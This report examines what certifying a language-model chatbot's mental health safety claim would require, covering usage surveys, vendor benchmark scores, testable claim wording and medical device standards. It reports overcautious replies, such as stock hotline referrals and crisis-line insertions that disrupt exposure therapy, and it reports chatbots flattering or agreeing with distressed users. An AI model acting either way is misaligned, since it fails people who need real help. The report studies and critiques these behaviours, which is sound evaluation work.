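# What it should take to certify a mental health safety claim for a language model

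## What would be certified, and why language models are hard to certify

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a conversation, one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Many people now talk to these chatbots about their distress, and developers respond with safety claims. A safety claim states that a named product behaves safely in stated circumstances, and parents, schools or regulators may rely on it. Developers usually support such a claim with a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test conversations with a mark for each reply. Certification is more demanding because a body other than the developer must examine the product and formally state that it meets certain requirements.

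### Who is asking

Nearly one fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The figure matches a November 2025 survey of 1,009 young people by the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of those who took advice from chatbots, 63% had told nobody and 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, though RAND's researchers warn that the helpfulness rating may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter.

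Figures for adults depend heavily on the question. The health policy organisation KFF asked 1,343 US adults in early 2026 whether they had sought mental health information from AI in the past year. In KFF's *Poll* (2026), 16% said yes, including 28% of those under 30 and 30% of the uninsured. Of those who said yes, 58% did not follow up with a professional. Pew Research Center asked about emotional support instead. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults and 20% of those under 30 said they used chatbots for it. For adolescents in England, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 3%. Some of the gap between 3% and 19% may be real, but some is probably due to wording, since RAND asked about advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes ordinary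 stress such as that before exams.

Heavy use of chatbots has not produced much confidence in them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% think they do more to help. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but were if anything more likely to think they do more to hurt (41%).

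None of these surveys counts people in danger. The main source for that is *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in October 2025. It estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood, often with grandiose ideas), and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 1.2 million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania each week.

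These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose an automatic detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of them truly at risk, it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. A modest change in the detector could therefore change the estimate a lot. For certification, the order of magnitude is still enough to show that a failure that looks negligible as a percentage can affect thousands of people.

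### Five kinds of product

Users can ask a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, about almost anything. GAO reports expert warnings that these chatbots can be dangerous as a source of mental health advice, and notes that they tend to agree with users and reinforce their perspective. Companies design companion chatbots for relationships and entertainment, or for emotional wellbeing. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, distinguishes the two types but adds that people also use general-purpose chatbots for personal and emotional purposes.

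Wellness apps claim to support general wellbeing but don't claim to diagnose or treat, which can keep them outside US medical device rules. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps together, and attributes demand for both partly to loneliness and a shortage of providers. Developers of purpose-built therapy chatbots say they train them on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, and the chatbots may teach exercises or offer support between counselling sessions. Experts told GAO that some of the marketing could lead users to expect care comparable to a professional's.

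In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an advisory committee meeting on regulated digital mental health devices. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines such a device, for the purposes of that meeting, as a digital product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription therapy app containing a language model, for adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy.

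The same model could underlie all five products. They differ largely in their intended use, which is the purpose the manufacturer claims, and a user may neither know nor care which kind they are using. A certificate should therefore cover the deployed configuration rather than the model alone. That configuration includes the model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters, memory and interface, as users encounter them.

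GAO confirmed that, as of November 2026, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had yet to authorise a generative AI device of any kind, among more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. That broader statement may depend on how one counts. The consultancy Innolitics, in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, points to UpDoc, a cleared device with a voice agent that talks to patients in a limited role. The FDA does authorise narrower software for psychiatric conditions. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page on an app maker's website, gives the example of Motivista, a prescription product for negative symptoms of schizophrenia that is not conversational AI and was cleared in July 2026.

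Patients may still get AI therapy that has not been authorised. Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA can choose not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while manufacturers collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that two behavioural health companies have joined. Limbic offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent, under a clinician's oversight. SonderMind plans an app to accompany therapy or medication, and excludes people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. That rules out many of the users OpenAI was trying to count, and a general-purpose chatbot has no similar way to exclude them.

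### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements. If a smoke alarm is required to reach 85 decibels at three metres, a technician sets it off and measures the sound. Validation checks that a product which meets its requirements also serves its users' needs in real use. People need the alarm to wake them so they can get out, and young children can sleep through one that meets the loudness requirement. For certification, an outside testing laboratory examines samples, confirms that the alarm meets the standard and lets the manufacturer print the laboratory's mark on the box.

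A chatbot's written requirements would come from a behavioural specification, which describes how the model should and should not respond in given situations. The specification might require that the reply to anyone who discloses a suicide plan include a working crisis line for that person's country. Testers can verify this by sending many disclosures and checking the replies. To validate the requirement, they would have to find out whether people who receive such a reply go on to reach help. A chatbot could pass verification but fail validation, for instance because users find the hotline text cold and close the window.

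The mark on the smoke alarm also rests on the unstated assumptions that the alarm in the shop behaves like the alarm in the laboratory and that it will behave the same way next month. Neither assumption is safe for a language model.

### Why the same message gets different replies

Language models are nondeterministic in practice: they can give different outputs to the same input. Most of this is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, adds it to the text, and starts again. The standard conversion is

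p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a setting that the developer chooses. Three candidates with scores of 3, 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they get about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so a lower temperature favours the front runner. But small chances pile up over a whole reply. If the front runner had a 99% chance at every step, a reply of 200 tokens would follow it all the way through only about 13% of the time. Each draw also shapes the ones after it, and a reply that starts with sympathy may end somewhere quite different from one that starts with a list of tips.

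A developer can set the software to always choose the most likely token. The output may still vary, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of addition can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1. If the machine first adds the 1 to −10²⁰, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the split can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies diverge from there. Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, but this usually slows the software down.

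Context is a different sort of cause. Along with the user's words, the model processes the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever the product has stored about the user from previous weeks. Two people who type the same sentence therefore usually give the model different inputs. Their messages may also go to different models, since OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

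Developers also change the model, sometimes without telling anybody, and the name users see may not reflect the change. Two versions of GPT-5 from 2025 scored 27% and 92% on OpenAI's own test of difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI announced that improvement, but a user or an outside tester would have had trouble noticing a smaller, unannounced decline.

Switching off a model's randomness, at least when a conversation turns to suicide, would let investigators replay a bad reply exactly, but it would do little to help certifiers. A deterministic model gives one fixed reply to each exact input, and people in distress phrase things in many different ways. They misspell, hint, joke, and mention a suicide plan in the middle of a question about homework. Any small change of wording is a new input, and a good reply to the old wording does not guarantee a good reply to the new one.

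Suppose there are 100 equally common ways of disclosing a plan. A model with randomness fails on each of them 2% of the time, while a second model, without randomness, always fails on two and never on the rest. Users as a group face a 2% failure rate from both. A tester who tries ten of the wordings, once each, has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure from the first model and about an 81% chance with the second. Removing the randomness has only concentrated the failures on people who use the two bad wordings, who now get a bad reply every time. Always taking the top token might also lower the average failure rate, if the bad replies come mostly from unlucky draws, and that would be a good reason to do it. But the developer would have to show the improvement by testing across many wordings, which is the same work as before.

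Testers also cannot try every wording. A message with 20 places where the writer could choose among three phrasings has about 3.5 billion versions, and a second message multiplies that number. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices. According to MedTech Dive, the agency accepts in its discussion paper that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It suggests a "competency-based assessment" instead, modeled on how the medical profession judges physicians, through exams, supervision and public reporting. A third party could certify that failures of a defined kind are rarer than a stated rate, in a defined population of conversations, for one deployed configuration, but nobody can certify that a chatbot will never fail a person in crisis.

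Such a certificate needs a claim that a test could refute and a hazard analysis, like those required by medical device standards, that lists the ways the product could hurt someone. Testers then need conversations that resemble those of people in distress, a reliable way to grade the replies, and enough conversations to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Test conversations cannot show how a reply affects the person who receives it, so the product must then be tested with people, and also in clinical trials if its maker claims that it treats a disorder. For a wellness app that makes no such claim, oversight has to rely more on consumer law and voluntary badges. Because the model will change, perhaps within weeks, the certificate also needs a rule for when it lapses.

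## Wording a claim so that it can be tested

No test could refute a safety claim like "Our chatbot responds with care." Developers usually publish a number, which is better, but it often measures something narrower than readers would assume.

### What developers publish

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about sensitive conversations. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with its desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 91% cannot show how often suicidal users get good or bad replies. It does support the claim that the new version did better than the old one on these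 conversations, as marked by OpenAI's automated grader.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. In the category that covers psychosis and mania, the test score rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer failures. OpenAI estimated that failures in real traffic fell by 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. All three figures may be right, since they cover different conversations and the clinicians' comparison used a different older model. But readers can't tell from a percentage reduction alone how often the product still fails. A 65% reduction could take the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

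"Desired behaviour" may also be a lower standard than it sounds. In a technical addendum, OpenAI defines its main measure as "not_unsafe", meaning that the reply contained nothing the relevant company policy disallows. The mental health scores there, 0.273 and 0.926, appear to be the 27% and 92% in the announcement. If so, a polite but useless reply could count as desired unless the policy disallows it.

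The scores also vary from one document to the next. In the addendum, the score for self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.933 for the October version. In the later system card for GPT-5.1 (the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests), OpenAI gives both versions 0.893, presumably because the test or the grader had changed. In the same card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health, below the 0.944 of the model it replaced.

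OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises against direct comparison with scores in earlier cards. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor on all the safety evaluations, but OpenAI ran the main ones without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT. A reader can infer that the model got no worse on OpenAI's hard cases, but not how often it fails in ChatGPT, where those safeguards apply and conversations are easier on average.

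A reader can sometimes infer part of what a claim omits. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no starting rate. If this means that the share of safe replies rose by half, it must have started at 67% or lower, because otherwise it would now exceed 100%. On that reading, at least a third of the earlier replies in those tests, which OpenAI designed to be challenging, did not count as safe.

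Anthropic's results show why a claim has to name the whole product, including the system prompt. Anthropic tests how its Claude models respond to suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk. This figure can't be used to rank the product against OpenAI's, which scored 91% on deliberately hard conversations. With the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with them largely by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that builds a companion app on the same model has to write its own system prompt, so it does not automatically get the fix. In September 2026, Anthropic again reported mixed results for the Mythos 5.1 model and better handling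 of harmful requests on claude.ai.

Google's models appear in two independent tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Newer models had improved significantly with users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. This is evidence of an industry trend, but a buyer could not use it to vouch for a particular version of Gemini. The data company Scale AI tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on its own benchmark, DistressBench. They recognised distress but failed to refer the user to crisis resources in about 35% of test conversations. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports the figure correctly in its text, but its title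 wrongly presents it as a share of chatbots rather than of conversations.

Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers and health plans, tested its own product on VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark that grades simulated conversations about suicide risk. Mathew reports a score of 82 out of 100 in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*. The product first scored 76. Staff saw from the results that it did too little for users in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing over to a clinician, and they improved that part. This was sensible engineering, but the second score comes from a test the team had already used to improve the product. Spring Health also co-led the development of the benchmark. The product scored higher than general-purpose chatbots, but it only helps members prepare for a first session with a provider, and it can hand them to a licensed clinician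 at any hour, so its lead does not show that it would do better with the chatbots' users. A score of 82 out of 100 also does not necessarily mean that 82 in every 100 conversations were safe.

### Cold replies and lethal ones

The missing 18 points could represent many slightly cold replies or a few terrible ones. In *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?*, Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty (2026) argue that a single score for every kind of failure understates what has been demonstrated about the most severe kind. They begin by defining a chatbot's role in a crisis as a bridge to human care rather than a treatment. On this view, the chatbot has to help the person reach someone who might make them better, but doesn't have to make them better itself.

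Whitmer and colleagues sort a system's possible failures in that role into four categories of increasing severity, from a cold or insufficient response to knowingly enabling harm. They also describe four types of evidence, from internal testing to real-world deployment. A developer would have to name the severity category that a claim addresses and support the claim with evidence appropriate to that category. The evidence would come in sequence, so that people at risk do not encounter an unvalidated system.

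A claim should set a separate limit for each kind of bad reply, because a single score can hide the most dangerous ones. Suppose two chatbots each give 20 bad replies in 1,000 test conversations. All 20 of the first chatbot's bad replies are cold, while the second gives 15 cold replies and tells five suicidal users which dose of a drug is lethal. Both score 98%. A developer could weight the score, for instance by counting each reply that gives a lethal dose as 100 cold ones, but could then offset one such reply by making 100 cold replies warmer. Separate limits prevent this. They also show where there is too little evidence, because 1,000 conversations may be plenty for estimating how often a chatbot is cold but far too few for a failure that occurs once in 5,000.

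The word "knowingly" makes a claim hard to test because testers cannot look up what a language model knew. They can instead check whether the user disclosed the danger earlier in the conversation. A question about the height of a bridge may come from a tourist, but it signals a suicide risk if the user wrote ten minutes earlier that they want to die.

### Rules that a tester can use

The meaning of "desired behaviour" in a claim comes from a behavioural specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2025, it said that the model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and empathetically to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk.

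The rule about beliefs comes closest to being testable. A simulated user can insist that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and a grader can check whether the reply agrees. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model tells the user that no aircraft can do this. "Pay closer attention" is not testable as written, because attention can't be seen in a reply and "closer" has no baseline. A tester would have to replace it with something visible, such as a direct question about suicidal thoughts after certain hints. Some of OpenAI's rules for teenagers are also easier to test than others. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18, which testers can check by trying to start one. It also wants the models to "reinforce healthy boundaries", but someone would first have to define what counts as doing so.

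Anthropic published its counterpart, a constitution, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. A tester can easily check whether Claude does this, but must still decide which messages indicate a risk to life. Users may also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Testers could use that provision to test for over-escalation.

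Some rules are absolute, and the child safety section of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude includes things the model must "NEVER" do, alongside appeals for special caution. A single violation would disprove the claim that a model never breaks such a rule, but the claim can't be confirmed by any number of passed tests, so a certifier would have to test whether the rate of violations stays below a stated maximum.

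### Following a bad rule

A certifier who only makes each rule testable and counts how often a chatbot follows it could certify a harmful chatbot. A chatbot that follows a bad rule 99.9% of the time would pass, even though it is reliably harmful. Some critics think automatic hotline referral is such a rule.

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some chatbots give people in crisis only a stock referral because this limits their developers' liability. A teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a template may feel dismissed and not try again. Others cannot afford the available services or have had bad experiences with them. Kaveladze and colleagues propose modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to spot warning signs. A chatbot in this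 role would ask directly about risk, stay engaged and work out a feasible next step with the user. It could even help the user rehearse a call to a crisis line.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and propose a staged exit in which the chatbot explains its limits and offers choices. Their paper is conceptual, and its main illustration is one anonymous user's post. Kaveladze and colleagues also offer an argument rather than a trial. They do not compare the outcomes of people who got a hotline number with those of people whom a chatbot kept talking to. A referral that a company adopted to protect itself could still save a user, so the company's motive doesn't settle whether referrals help. The group also has competing interests. Several members have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot, and the legal safe harbours the group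 suggests for developers who follow crisis support guidelines would also limit liability.

There is also evidence of the opposite fault. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer users to resources. According to Voss, the gap was widest in longer conversations, where the models fell back on empathetic language. This finding is compatible with the complaint from Kaveladze and colleagues, who also want referral, but with engagement before and during it. They cite a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot in a crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. The better rule therefore requires both engagement and a contact.

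A second criticism concerns therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient retells the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is survivable. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 250 scenarios from this treatment and had three other models grade the replies. In one scenario, a client relives a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. A therapist following the protocol would only ask for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead told the client that they were safe, led them through a breath and mentioned a crisis line. The graders flagged 274 cases in which a model offered crisis resources inappropriately. In 49 cases Gemini mistook the memory for a present emergency, and it told a client recalling a hostage situation to follow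 the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

The title attributes the problem to safety training, but the experiment did not compare the same model with and without it. The problem also looks avoidable. Gemini accounted for 139 of the 274 insertions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two, which Suhas and colleagues attribute to better-calibrated training. They also report that the quality of replies collapsed at the highest level of risk, but only six of the 250 scenarios were at that level, and the graders agreed poorly on what was therapeutically appropriate. More fundamentally, a crisis line may be a good thing to mention when somebody describes an assault to a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT at two in the morning, because that person is not in supervised treatment. The same sentence can be a mistake in a therapy app, so a specification has to fit the intended use.

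Clinicians will not always agree on that fit. Researchers at Stanford (2026) describe three clinical frameworks (safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed) that they consider incompatible and impossible to average, and they ask developers to declare which ones they used in testing. A certifier could require that declaration and then test the specification by looking for a bad reply that would pass and a good one that would fail, both of which are easy to find. CIP's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* gives an example of the first. A user says they have been feeling hopeless, and the chatbot answers with a brief apology and the number of the 988 crisis line. A typical benchmark gives this reply full marks, though a trained clinician would call it mediocre. The therapist's bare request for a distress rating is an example of the second, since a rubric that rewards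 warmth would mark it down.

### An example claim

A claim written with these problems in mind might read, "When an adult states suicidal intent, product X, version Y, asks about immediate danger and gives a working crisis contact within two turns, in at least 99% of such conversations." This claim has six parts, and the tester still has to make a decision about each.

| Part | Wording | What the tester has to settle |
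|---|---|---|
| Population | an adult | Which countries and languages, and how the product estimates age |
| Trigger | states suicidal intent | Which phrases count, and whether hints or fiction do |
| Behaviour | asks about immediate danger and gives a working crisis contact | Whether somebody answers the number, and whether it serves the user's country |
| Deadline | within two turns | What a turn is, and when the count starts |
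| Rate | at least 99% of such conversations | Which mix of conversations the percentage refers to |
| Version | product X, version Y | Which system prompt, filters and memory settings come with the model |

A turn is one reply by the product, counted from the first reply after the user's statement. When a user writes, "I'm going to end it tonight," the chatbot passes if it asks whether they are in danger right now and, in its next reply, gives a crisis line that works where they live. It fails if it gives a hotline number without asking the question, or if it talks warmly with the user but doesn't give the number until its sixth reply. Without a deadline, a grader who only checked whether the number appeared would give the slow chatbot the same mark as the one that passed.

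The trigger is deliberately narrow. It excludes statements such as "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up", which express a wish rather than an intent. A developer who wants credit for noticing such hints would need a second claim with its own tests. Transluce's results suggest that both this claim and a third, about users who present their plans as fiction, would be harder to meet.

The rate is measured per conversation because a rate per message would let many harmless replies dilute one failure. If each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning in a given week had one such conversation, even a 1% failure rate would affect 12,000 people. To support a 99% claim statistically, a developer needs more test conversations than most people would guess.

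The model version goes out of date faster than any other part of the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for an October update, followed the Astra card by five weeks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came six weeks after that. The model's settings also matter. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August 2026 models at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the models that way, and a certificate for that setting would not automatically cover the others.

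The severity ladder helps to reveal a gap in the example claim. A chatbot could ask about danger, give a working phone number, then answer a question about lethal doses, and still pass. Covering that failure requires a separate claim about enabling harm, with a limit far below 1%.

The claim also needs a matching limit on over-escalation, because a chatbot could otherwise satisfy the claim by asking every user about danger and giving every user a hotline. The limit might read: "When an adult talks about distress with no sign of present danger, product X, version Y, directs them to crisis or emergency services in no more than 5% of such conversations." The 5% is only an illustration. Suppose that among 100,000 adult users in a week, 150 state suicidal intent and 10,000 talk about ordinary distress, each in one conversation. A product that only just met both limits would fail one or two people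 in the first group and send 500 in the second to services they did not need.

Whether 500 is too many depends on what happens to them. A gentle mention of a helpline does most people little harm, but pressing somebody to call an ambulance can do a lot, so a certifier might set a stricter limit for cases involving emergency services. Companies also mean different things by escalation. At Spring Health, escalation brings in a clinician. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so a suicidal user who got a referral from ChatGPT still had to contact the service themselves.

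Asking a clarifying question does not count against the chatbot under either limit. If a user writes "I'm done with all this" and the chatbot cannot tell whether they mean their job or their life, it can ask. The answer will often make clear which rule applies, although some people in danger will say that they are fine.

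## What medical device software standards require, and where a language model does not fit

A claim about crisis contacts covers only one way a chatbot can hurt somebody. Medical device manufacturers have to look for the others before they sell anything, and they mostly follow two international standards. ISO 14971 covers risk in any medical device, while IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains software. Neither binds the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, but a certifier could borrow from both. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), one official stressed ISO 14971 for therapy devices built on generative AI and named missed crises, misinterpreted symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content as potential hazards.

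### From hazard to harm

ISO confirmed the current edition of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) in March 2025. Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, divides the risk management process into six steps. The manufacturer writes a plan, assesses the risks, controls them, evaluates the overall remaining risk, reviews the work before release, and keeps collecting information after release. The plan must state beforehand which risks are acceptable. This is useful for a chatbot developer, because someone who has already seen a 3% rate of missed disclosures will be tempted to set the limit at 4%.

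Assessment starts from the intended use, but the manufacturer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A wellness app's terms may exclude people in crisis, but some of them will predictably use it anyway, so a manufacturer following the standard would have to work out what happens to them.

The analysis then follows a chain. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as water on a shop floor. A sequence of events leads to a hazardous situation, in which somebody meets the hazard: an assistant forgets the warning sign and a customer walks across. Harm is the injury that may follow. Most people who cross a wet floor don't fall, and a guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains that an annex to the standard therefore splits the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

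P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. If one customer in ten crosses the floor while it is wet, and one in 200 of those breaks a bone, the probability of harm per customer is 1 in 2,000. Risk combines this probability with the severity of the harm.

Some practitioners dislike the formula. In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange on a professional forum, O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that the annex creates no requirements. Separating P1 from P2 is still useful for chatbots because testers can estimate only P1, by counting missed disclosures in test conversations. P2 depends on what a person does after the conversation ends. When manufacturers cannot estimate a probability, they usually assume the worst case or rank the risk by severity alone.

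Manufacturers must consider risk controls in a fixed order, starting with making the design itself safe, then adding protective measures, and finally relying on warnings and training. A company could design a sleep app to offer fixed exercises instead of open conversation, which removes most chances to mishandle a disclosure. If it wants conversation, it can add a detector that brings in a clinician. A notice that the app is not for emergencies should be the last choice because users may ignore it. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's committee that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings.

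Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The manufacturer must also look for new risks that the controls create, and for a chatbot the obvious one is over-escalation.

### One coded hint, from hazard to test

On some internet forums, "catching the bus" is a euphemism for suicide. Suppose a user tells a wellness chatbot, "I'm catching the bus on Friday, so my sister has the cat now." A risk file might trace the case like this:

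| Element | In this case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot misses a disclosure of suicidal intent |
| Sequence of events | The user hints in code, the model takes the bus literally, and the reply wishes them a good trip |
| Hazardous situation | A person with a plan for Friday relies on a product that has not recognised the danger |
| Harm | Injury or death |
| Risk control | A separate detector reads each message in context and, if it finds a possible hint, instructs the model to ask directly about suicide |
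| Verification | Test conversations with coded hints, and with people who really are taking a bus |
| Residual risk | Hints that the detector still misses, and needless questions to travellers |

Engineers could disagree about what counts as the hazard in the first row. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, shows that when a bug makes software display the wrong medication, the bug, the display and the medication all fit the definition of a hazard. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* takes the stricter view that software is never a source of harm by itself and only contributes to the sequence of events. A manufacturer can choose either convention if it applies it consistently, because both lead to the same control and the same test.

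Suppose the chatbot misses 20% of such hints without the detector, and one miss in 1,000 leads to serious harm. The probability of harm is then 1 in 5,000 per conversation with a coded hint. If the detector cuts misses to 2%, that probability falls to 1 in 50,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess and could be ten times too low, but the detector would still remove nine tenths of the risk if the hints it misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. They may be more dangerous, since the people who hide their plans best could also be the most determined.

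To verify the control, the manufacturer must show that it exists in the product and that it works. A tester first confirms, for instance from the logs, that the released version sends every message through the detector, and then runs the conversations. To pass, the product might have to answer at least 98% of the coded hints with a direct question in its next reply, and give a crisis referral to no more than 5% of the real bus passengers.

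### What IEC 62304 adds

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sorts software into three safety classes by the worst harm that a failure could cause. The class determines how much the manufacturer has to document.

| Class | Worst outcome of a failure | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Development plan, requirements, system tests, versions and problems |
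| B | An injury that is not serious | The same, plus the architecture and the tests of units and of how they work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same as B, plus a detailed design for each unit |

The manufacturer chooses the class by assuming a probability of 1 that the software will fail. The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption is only for choosing the class. A chatbot that will foreseeably talk with people in crisis would be in class C unless something outside the software, such as a clinician who reads every reply before it goes out, makes the risk acceptable.

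The manufacturer must also be able to trace each requirement to its test, and each risk control to the hazard it addresses. In the bus example, the trace runs from the hazard to a requirement ("when the detector flags a message, the next reply asks directly about suicide"), then to a set of test conversations, and then to their result for one numbered version. An engineer who wants to drop a slow test can then see which hazard would no longer be covered.

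Problem resolution is the standard's procedure for faults that turn up later. Suppose a mother reports that the chatbot wished her son a good trip. The company has to write a problem report, investigate, tell the people affected, make any change under change control, look for similar reports, and verify the fix. With ordinary software, an engineer can often reproduce the fault, repair it, and confirm that it is gone. A language model may give a good reply the second time even if nothing has changed, so the engineer has to replay the conversation many times, in several wordings, before and after the repair.

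Following all of this would still not show that a product helps anyone. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that the standard, as the FDA recognises it, does not cover validation or final release, even when the device is entirely software.

### Standards still in draft

The next edition of IEC 62304 will not settle the matter soon. The IEC abandoned an earlier attempt around the end of 2021, and the current working group had to address almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft soon, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The 2025 draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigour and extends the scope to all health software, including wellness apps. Its material on AI is in an annex that, according to IntuitionLabs, adds no mandatory requirements.

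Of the newer documents that deal directly with machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026) comes closest to covering language models, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Published in June 2026, it explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), by the testing and consulting organisation NSF, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", since language models are machine learning by the document's own definition. NSF also observes that the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs and a definable right answer. A program that examines photographs of moles can answer "benign" or "malignant", and a biopsy can show whether it was right, but no comparable test exists for a reply to the bus message.

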